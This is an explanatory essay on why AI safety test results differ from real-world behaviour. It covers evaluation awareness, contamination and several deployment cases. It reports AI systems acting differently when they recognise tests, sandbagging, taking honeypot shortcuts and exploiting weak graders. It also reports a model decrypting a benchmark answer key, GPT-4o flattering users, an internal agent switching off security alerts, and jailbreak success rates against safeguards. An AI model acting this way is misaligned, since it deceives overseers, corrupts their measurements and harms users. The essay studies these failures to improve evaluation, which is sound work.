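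Most of the evidence on contamination comes from tests of ability, where leaked answers are easy to find and right answers are easy to check. One recent case involves BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers reach the public web through papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, and that a model can find them in its search results while it takes the test. This can happen even if the answers were not in the model's training data.

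An unsigned summary of the case, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, reports straightforward contamination in nine of 1,266 problems. In two more, the model guessed that it was in an evaluation, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. Those 11 problems are 0.87% of the test, so they could have added less than one percentage point to the score. The 0.87% rate comes from a set-up with several cooperating agents, which read far more material than a single agent does. With one agent, the rate was 0.24%.

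The effect on the score was therefore tiny, but the two unusual cases also matter for safety tests. An agent with web access might look up a suspicious request and find the paper that published it as a test item. The result would then be contaminated even if the tester had kept the prompts out of the training data.

### What gives a test away

In those two cases, a model recognised the test before the leak. According to the same summary, the cues included the questions' extreme specificity and obscure personal content. Specificity is a cue because few people ask a chatbot a question with six unrelated conditions and exactly one answer.

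Safety tests also contain cues that can reveal them as tests. A benchmark prompt is often a single blunt request from a user with no history and no reason for asking. An agent test may put a motive for misconduct within a few files of an easy opportunity for it. In one Apollo Research scenario, which is unlike most office work, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then has to give a copy to an "AI Safety Review Board" that will refuse the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking.

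*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was an early measurement of how well models notice such cues. Models judged whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from a test or from real use. The study scored their judgements by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and a human comparison group reached 0.92. Both people and models found tests easier to spot among agents' transcripts than among chats. The models also identified a test's purpose far more often than they would have by guessing.

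These figures measure an ability to recognise tests when someone raises the subject. A model that can do this may not do it unprompted.

Researchers therefore also search the reasoning that a model writes before it answers for signs that it recognises the test. These signs are hard to identify, because an agent may reread its instructions for hidden requirements just to be careful, or inspect the tools in its environment as part of its task. A strict grader counts a case only if the model treats the situation as artificial in its reasoning.

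### Recognition that grew during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, used written reasoning to find out where this behaviour starts. It examined a stretch of the training of OpenAI's o3 that came before any safety training. The training at this stage used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to improve the model's abilities. Over this stretch, the share of answers on alignment tests whose reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on alignment scenarios. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

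Metagaming, the wider category of reasoning about grading or oversight, rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in a scenario where the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

Incentives in the scenario made a large difference to how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In one quiz, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, or "sandbag". Its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block deployment, and this reasoning did not increase. A rate of evaluation awareness therefore depends on the particular tests as well as the model, and a developer could change it by swapping a few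 scenarios.

As training went on, the model also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" more often for whoever or whatever might be checking its work. It used "Redwood", the name of a research organisation, loosely for things to do with evaluation, alignment or deception. The researchers found these usages only by reading many transcripts, and a search for the word "test" would have missed them.

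### Rates that different methods produce

Later published rates come from different methods. Apollo Research also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the news site Forkast reported how often the model said it was aware of an alignment test. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. An investigator reviews each transcript with these tools, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

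| Model | What counts as awareness | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| o3, start of the training stretch | Written reasoning mentions an alignment test | 2% |
| o3, end of the training stretch | The same | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, a checkpoint | The model puts its awareness into words | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal readouts link awareness to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
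| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The two 43% figures are unrelated, since one counts statements that a reader can see and the other counts internal signs that a judge model considered influential. The fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to interpret because GPT-5.6 Sol may recognise fewer tests or merely write about them less often.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses evaluation awareness together with external validity. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, OpenAI observed the same day that each new generation of its models shows more evaluation awareness. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra had already reported more signs of it than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware, including when it did not say so,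 and thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. The upward trend seems clear enough for OpenAI's models, but "always" is an extrapolation, and even if it proved correct, readers would not know how much to correct any score.

### What recognition could do to a score

Suppose a safety test has 1,000 items and the model recognises 400 of them as a test. It gives an unsafe answer to 1% of those, which makes 4, and to 6% of the other 600, which makes 36. The test reports 40 failures in 1,000, or 4%. In general,

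reported failure rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Here r is the share of items the model recognises, f₁ is its failure rate on those, and f₂ is its failure rate on the rest:

0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%

If nothing in ordinary use looks like a test, the model will fail on 6% of comparable requests, not the 4% the developer reported.

This conclusion holds only if real requests are as difficult as the test items and the model never mistakes a customer for a tester. The second condition seems nearly right for spontaneous reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT replies they sampled and about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal conversations with its coding agent.

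The conclusion also assumes that recognition caused the lower failure rate, which is much harder to establish. The 400 items may be recognisable because they are blunt, and blunt requests are easy to refuse. In that case, the model would fail on 1% of them even if it didn't recognise them as test items, and customers who sent the same mixture of blunt and subtle requests would get unsafe answers 4% of the time, as in the test. Both explanations fit the same 40 failures, so counting the items the model recognised can't show which is correct.

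The o3 study gives good reasons not to assume an effect. In the survey scenario, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its misconduct rate ended close to where it started. Changes between that stage and the released model were mixed. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In the quiz that rewarded sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Even the improvement in the log scenario is ambiguous, because the model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons or may only have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to distinguish the two.

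Anthropic's measure is stricter because it counts only cases where awareness is connected to a choice. But cheema objects that the card for Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of which way those choices went or how large the effect was. The model could choose to behave better, behave worse, or just remark that the situation looks staged, which Anthropic's written principles for Claude explicitly allow. In the same principles, Anthropic asks Claude to act as if the consequences may be real. A reader who knows only the 43% can't tell whether to adjust Anthropic's results upwards, downwards or not at all.

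### Experiments that change the cue

To show that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change what the model believes about the situation without changing the task. Apollo Research did this by removing or adding signs of awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour became more common when these signs were removed and less common when they were added. For those models and scenarios, a recognisable test made the model look safer than it was.

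*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small experiment using a honeypot, a test environment with a deliberately easy opportunity to cheat. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." to the start of the prompt, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

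The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice also chose the line because it had the strongest effect in earlier trials, so other wordings might have had less. Still, the drop was 27 points in one model and 4 in its predecessor, so a correction worked out for one version may not suit the next.

Before this, Fable 5.2 had looked remarkably honest. It cheated in about 10% of runs on a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it also cheated when peralice gave it an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and it seemed about as prone as Opus 5.5 to overclaim and to exploit weak graders. The difference could arise because Fable 5.2 recognised the honeypots as tests, or because it had been trained on similar ones, which would resemble contamination. The added line shows that the cue matters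 on one honeypot, but training could still explain the results on the others.

### When the model mistakes the purpose of the test

In OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six of the company's models they compared had a lower success rate in tests than in real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do about it, and compared decisions that depended on a similar distinction in both settings. Much of the worry about evaluation awareness assumes the opposite pattern, that a model will behave better once it recognises a test.

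The gap was largest for the models whose reasoning most often misstated the test's objective. This suggests that the models were trying to pass but had misunderstood what counted as passing. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this by changing what the model was told. Telling it only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it.

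Brinsa reports that GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92% of the time when the stated purpose was to check whether it respects warnings, but 18% of the time when the stated purpose was to check whether it resists prompt injection. This is probably because a model watching for planted instructions has reason to distrust a warning it finds in a file. Ignoring planted text would be the right response in an injection test, but the warning here was genuine.

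The 74-point difference compares results after a helpful hint with results after a misleading one. It doesn't measure how far the test departs from real use, since testers don't normally state either purpose. The experiment is still stronger evidence than the comparison with production. If warnings in production are plainer than the test's invented ones, that alone would make all six models do better there, whatever they took the test to be for. Six models are also too few to establish a link between wrong guesses and large gaps. The experiment avoids both problems because the task stays the same and only the stated purpose changes.

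It may also help to reconcile OpenAI's result with the one for Fable 5.2. The line that peralice added mentions a benchmark, but it also reveals that the benchmark measures behaviour, which is close to stating the objective. Given OpenAI's evidence, the second detail could be the one that matters. Giving Fable 5.2 each detail separately would be a simple way to find out.

A wrong guess about the objective reverses the earlier arithmetic. If the model again recognises 40% of the items but misreads their purpose and fails on 10% of them, the test reports

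0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 6% = 7.6%

although the model would fail on only 6% of comparable requests in use. The developer would then be publishing a score that is too harsh. This is a poor source of comfort, because models can misread real instructions too. Brinsa cites an agent inside OpenAI that took a request not to send Slack messages to cover monitoring notifications as well, and switched off security alerts.

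Scores on tests of dangerous abilities could instead be too low, because a model that recognised such a test could do badly on purpose and look less dangerous than it is. Mowshowitz raises this possibility for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored slightly lower than its predecessor on one group of biological tests. He presents it as a worry, and a small decline could have many ordinary causes.

Test recognition can also distort comparisons between versions of a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested. Suppose an old and a new model both fail on 4% of a test and on 1% of the items they recognise, but the old one recognises 40% of the items and the new one 60%. The failure rate on unrecognised items is then 6% for the old model and 8.5% for the new one (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 8.5% = 4%). If recognition has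 no effect on behaviour, equal scores do reflect similar behaviour. Mowshowitz leans towards the view that the similar scores hide worse behaviour, and writes that they "indicate we are losing ground".

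## Cases in which test results and real outcomes differed

Test scores alone can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaves worse than its results suggest. That requires comparing test results with what happens outside the test, which developers or researchers have done in four well-documented cases. In three, models behaved worse with real users than their test results had suggested. In the fourth, models proved less dangerous in a laboratory than their test results had suggested.

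### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. By Sunday, the company could see that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

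OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update was approved for release. Before release, the company ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of prompts that no user sees, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

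The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made this work part of its launch process. It launched the model on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' vague unease.

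The A/B test met most of the conditions that benchmarks fail to meet. People used the release version of the real product and wrote their own messages. However, the assumption that the measurement captures the harm was false. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, and users may very much like being told that their rash business plan is brilliant.

The update also trained the model on user approval, by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because the model had been trained partly to win approval, its good result on a test that measured approval was not very informative. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, which suggests that testing them one at a time would not have exposed the problem either.

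It is less certain that an off-the-shelf test would have caught the April problem. A model could do fairly well on the sycophancy questions that Gringras used and still encourage someone to pursue a bad idea. Researchers have since written tests that are closer to that problem. *FIGS* (2026), for example, covers conversations of several turns and is designed not to penalise a model for showing empathy.

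The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule testers' "vibe checks". OpenAI largely agreed, and promised to add sycophancy tests and to block launches on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results look good. But OpenAI didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that later caused no trouble. If they object to half of all updates, their doubts are poor evidence against any one of them. Even so, a few more days of testing would have done much less harm than sending this update to hundreds of millions of people.

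### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Four months later, OpenAI disclosed another weakness. *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) said that the company's safeguards work more reliably in "common, short exchanges" and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

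OpenAI gave no rates, and its statement is good evidence mainly because the company had nothing to gain by inventing the weakness. Families have also sued. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. dig.watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over a teenager, denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help. These are allegations and a defence, not findings. Evidence of a referral would not rule out a later failure, because the model in OpenAI's own example fails after giving one.

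A test that sends one request and grades one answer covers only the beginning of a conversation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) shows how much a developer's existing tests can miss. On OpenAI's adaptation of StrongREJECT, the August version of ChatGPT's default model gave safe answers to between 92.6% and 96.7% of the prompts, depending on the category. In October, OpenAI ran the same version on two new sets of difficult conversations. It scored 27.3% on those with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania and 50.7% on those about emotional reliance. The updated model, released on 3 October, scored 92.6% and 97.6% on the same sets.

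Like OpenAI's other difficult prompts, the new sets consist of cases chosen because earlier models failed on them, so low first scores in August were to be expected. Those scores don't show that ChatGPT failed most people in a crisis. The new sets also differ from StrongREJECT in subject and length. Part of the improvement in October may be limited to the kinds of case described in OpenAI's written guides, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its progress.

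Even a small failure rate matters because so many people are involved. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Based on the 500 million weekly users in April 2025, that would be 750,000 people. OpenAI also reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of hard, long conversations.

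Later system cards describe changes to the tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the difficult conversations are typically very long and already contain bad replies from older models. These conversations show whether a new model will recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but the user's messages are fixed in advance. For the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced simulated users who react to what the model writes, and began grading every reply in these conversations instead of only the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of safe replies for four models.

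| Model | Self-harm | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 84.2% | 81.8% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 97.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 99.9% | 96.3% |

These are shares of replies, and someone in distress receives many replies. If 8.7% of replies are unsafe and each conversation has 20 of them, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply depends on how the failures are spread. If they occur independently, it is

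1 − 0.913²⁰ ≈ 84%

If they all fall in the same few conversations, it could be as low as about 9%. A per-conversation figure would settle this and be easier for readers to relate to a person's experience.

Results from the new tests do not always match what OpenAI observes in real use. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on self-harm, with both simulated users and fixed conversations, yet OpenAI observed no increase in bad responses when it tried the model on real users. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in the offline test but better in early measurements of real use. The simulated users may push harder than real ones. Small trials may also miss a real decline. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a trial with 100,000 messages would include only about 50 such messages.

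OpenAI has since changed the product as well as the tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another for a limited time. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. Without the starting rate, a reader can't tell whether that means a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the danger, first without system-level safeguards and then with the notes added, so a reader can separate the notes' contribution from the model's.

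In this case, it was wrong to assume that test prompts resemble real use. Each message in a short test may be realistic, but the test leaves out the hours of conversation that can precede such a message in real use.

### Medical advice with and without a person

The missing element can also be the user. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom decides what to mention and what to do with the answer, whereas an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and the model's answer is final. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the difference in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

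Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each until they agreed on the right level of care, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a sensible person might consider. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

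The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named a relevant condition on its own and in conversation with a participant. It also shows how often each model chose the right level of care on its own.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
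| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. Participants without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Accuracy fell in two stages. It was about 26 percentage points lower when the model talked to a person than when it worked alone. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important facts, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of these. Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer, because users did not adopt the correct suggestion. Carelessness doesn't fully explain this, since the models offered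 an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of them were correct, so users had to pick the right one from a list that was mostly wrong.

The models also made plain errors. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a standard benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark for humans, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

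The researchers then replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients identified the right level of care 57.3% of the time and a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates. Their answers were also far too uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. These results are a reason for caution about OpenAI's simulated users, although those play a different role and nobody has compared them with real people in the same way.

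The trial is strong evidence that these three chatbots did not help these participants, because random assignment makes other differences between the groups unlikely to explain the result. The gap between a model alone and a model with a user is harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. The gap was much smaller for the level of care, where listing more could not improve a score, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

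The participants were also not ill. They were paid £2.25 to read about someone else's symptoms, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly. The data come from August to October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with far more capable ones. Newer models may ask better questions, which would close part of the gap. A higher exam score alone would not show that they do, because the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition in nine cases out of ten, and what they lacked was mostly an ability that exams do not test.

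### Novices in a biology laboratory

Exam scores can overstate how much a model helps dangerous people as well as patients. Models have outscored experts on several written biology tests. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, every model OpenAI compared scored above the median expert's 22.1% on unpublished questions about laboratory problems in virology, but all scored below the experts' 54% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA. Developers treat such results as a reason for stronger safeguards, because a novice might get expert knowledge from the model.

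*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models helped novices carry out biology tasks in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks in a supervised laboratory. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, and the staff who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

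Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the study, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

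The trial had only nine completions, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and practised forecasters, asked separately, predicted 12% and 27%. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. These results are best read as showing a modest benefit of uncertain size, much smaller than the written scores had led people to expect.

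One explanation is that novices, like the patients in the Oxford trial, couldn't elicit the models' knowledge. Another is that they obtained this knowledge, but it wasn't enough for work that also requires hands-on practice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) offers some evidence for the second. On biology tests done at a computer, novices with AI got over 17% of answers right, against about 5% for those without, so untrained people could evidently use a model's knowledge in that setting. However, the two studies had different tasks and participants, so comparing them can't show how much each explanation contributes.

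Here too, the test did not capture the harm, but the error made the models look more dangerous than they were. For a developer deciding on safeguards, this is the less harmful mistake. A company that trusted the written scores in 2025 may have blocked some legitimate scientists, whereas one that wrongly dismissed such scores could have helped someone cause a disaster.

The result also gives no reassurance about current models. Participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 only for the last weeks. Developers have since released several stronger generations, and by July 2026 OpenAI was treating even the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 family as highly capable in biology. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate, because people will become more skilled with AI and may connect it to better tools. Most participants in the bacteriophage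 study from Anthropic's November card thought they had needed the model to finish in time. This is only their opinion, but it suggests that the 2025 result may already be out of date.

### What selected cases can prove

The April 2025 case showed that good offline results and satisfied trial users do not guarantee a harmless update, and the Oxford trial showed that a high exam score does not guarantee useful advice. The cases also show how test results and real outcomes can come to differ, which helps developers look for the same fault in their own tests.

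These cases don't show how often test results and real outcomes differ. OpenAI wrote at length about an update that went wrong, but companies seldom publish as much detail about updates that test well and then behave well. The Oxford and laboratory trials also drew attention because their results were surprising. Three cases of overconfidence and one of excessive alarm therefore don't mean that tests err towards optimism three times out of four.

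Researchers also can't count releases with no reported problems as successes. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Users noticed this fault within days because flattery is visible in almost any conversation, but a fault that appears only after a hundred messages, or only with people in distress, could have gone unnoticed in any of the other updates. To estimate how often test results and real outcomes differ, researchers would have to choose releases before knowing how they turn out, record predictions from the tests, and then measure the same behaviour in use, as Williams and colleagues did when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4.

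## Tests and reporting rules designed for deployed systems

Developers can fix a known fault in a test without knowing how often tests mislead. Several newer tests and reporting rules are meant to fix such faults. Each makes some of the hypothetical developer's five assumptions less uncertain but doesn't help with the others.

### AILuminate's grades for chat products

In December 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released AILuminate, a benchmark that grades complete chat products as well as bare models. A pharmacy could submit its chatbot with the system prompt and filters in place, instead of assuming that the product behaves like the bare model.

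The first version covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm, defamation and specialised advice on subjects such as health and law. It has 24,000 prompts, each a single message. Developers can practise on half of them, and MLCommons keeps the other 12,000 hidden for the official test. A written standard defines which replies count as violations for each hazard, and several judge models apply it together. A critic can therefore dispute the definition separately from the score, which is difficult when a benchmark has only a rubric for its judge.

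A violation rate means little to a customer on its own, so MLCommons compares it with the rate of a reference system built from openly available models and converts the result into a grade.

| Grade | Share of replies that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference system's share |
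| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference system's share |
| Poor | More than three times the reference system's share |

If the reference system violates the standard in 2% of its replies, a chatbot that does so in 0.9% is "very good" and one at 1.1% is only "good", although chance could produce a difference of that size even with 12,000 prompts. A chatbot at 2.9% is also "good", despite having more than twice as many violations as the one at 1.1%. The middle grades also compare a product with the reference system, which doesn't establish for a customer whether the product's failures are tolerable.

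The top grade allows fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 replies. If the judges wrongly flag one safe reply in 1,000, a chatbot that gives only safe replies would be marked for about 12 violations and could miss the grade. At this level, scores depend as much on the judges' accuracy as on the chatbot's safety.

MLCommons acknowledges uncertainty in the judges and the limits of testing with single messages. The safeguards that OpenAI found weakening in long conversations could fail completely there without affecting an AILuminate grade. The prompts also don't follow the proportions of ordinary use, so the grade cannot be used to estimate how often customers will get a bad answer. It applies only to the version that MLCommons tested, and the pharmacy would need a new grade after a large enough change to its chatbot.

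### Secret questions and public contests

Hidden prompts are also the main feature of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models do on tests written by the company's researchers. Gray Swan keeps the items private "so they stay out of training data". By early December 2026, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models, including these three from November.

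| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The misuse columns give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. The last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

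An attacker can try more than once. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards would be

1 − (1 − 0.014)⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

and for Gemini 4 Neon it would be about 95%. Real attempts are not independent. If the same few attacks always work and the rest never do, repeating a bad one gains nothing, while someone who knows a good one needs a single try. The published rate suits a comparison between models better than a claim that a determined attacker will fail.

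Gray Swan collects its attacks in public contests and has paid over $1 million in prizes. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to unnamed models, and 1,179 of the contestants got past a safeguard at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Contestants can adapt to each answer and try ideas that no benchmark author thought of, so their attacks are probably closer to a real attacker's than a fixed list is. The contests reveal little about how models respond to ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

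Secrecy protects test items from bloggers and web crawlers, but only partly from developers. A tester has to send each item to the model, and if the model runs on its developer's computers, the developer could in principle keep a copy. Secrecy also does not stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

The protection also means that readers can't examine the questions. If a company disputes its 5.7% figure, readers have to choose whom to believe. Gray Swan publishes its methods and an independence policy, which helps, but it has also worked with a company it rates, as one of the outside testers in Anthropic's September system card.

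### A scorecard for each configuration

The pharmacy could not tell from AILuminate's grade or the tracker's percentages which part of its chatbot caused a failure. Gringras proposes a scorecard with a separate result for each safety measure under each configuration. A pharmacy's scorecard might look like this, with invented figures.

| Measure | Bare model | With system prompt | With system prompt, filters and search |
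|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmful requests | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Answers harmless requests | 95% | 93% | 84% |
| Asks about other medicines first | 20% | 90% | 71% |

Most of the improvement here comes from the system prompt. The filters and search tool slightly increase refusals, but the finished product also refuses more harmless questions and more often fails to ask about other medicines. The average of the three measures rises from 71% for the bare model to about 85% for the product, which would look like a clear improvement and hide both problems.

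A company needs to know how scaffolds affect the model it ships, and pooled results can hide this. Gringras found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5%. Based on these figures, a developer with a limited budget might do better to add measures than configurations. But the 0.5% comes from pooled data, in which Opus 4.6's loss on sycophancy under map-reduce and Llama 4's gain nearly cancel out.

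The number of results grows quickly. A product with two system prompts, three languages and an optional memory has 12 configurations. Measuring five things in each gives 60 results, and at 300 prompts per result the developer would have to grade 18,000 answers for every release. If it compared each result with the previous release and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, about three of the 60 would appear to have changed even if nothing had. The developer could reasonably test only the most common configurations and those most likely to cause harm, provided the scorecard listed the ones left out.

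A scorecard does not make its prompts more realistic, so a developer who wants more realistic prompts needs something like OpenAI's replays of old conversations, with the tools and filters running.

### Which rules bind a developer

Most guidance on what developers may conclude from a test is voluntary. The main exception is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which makes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" a legal duty. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet such duties. Signing the code is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

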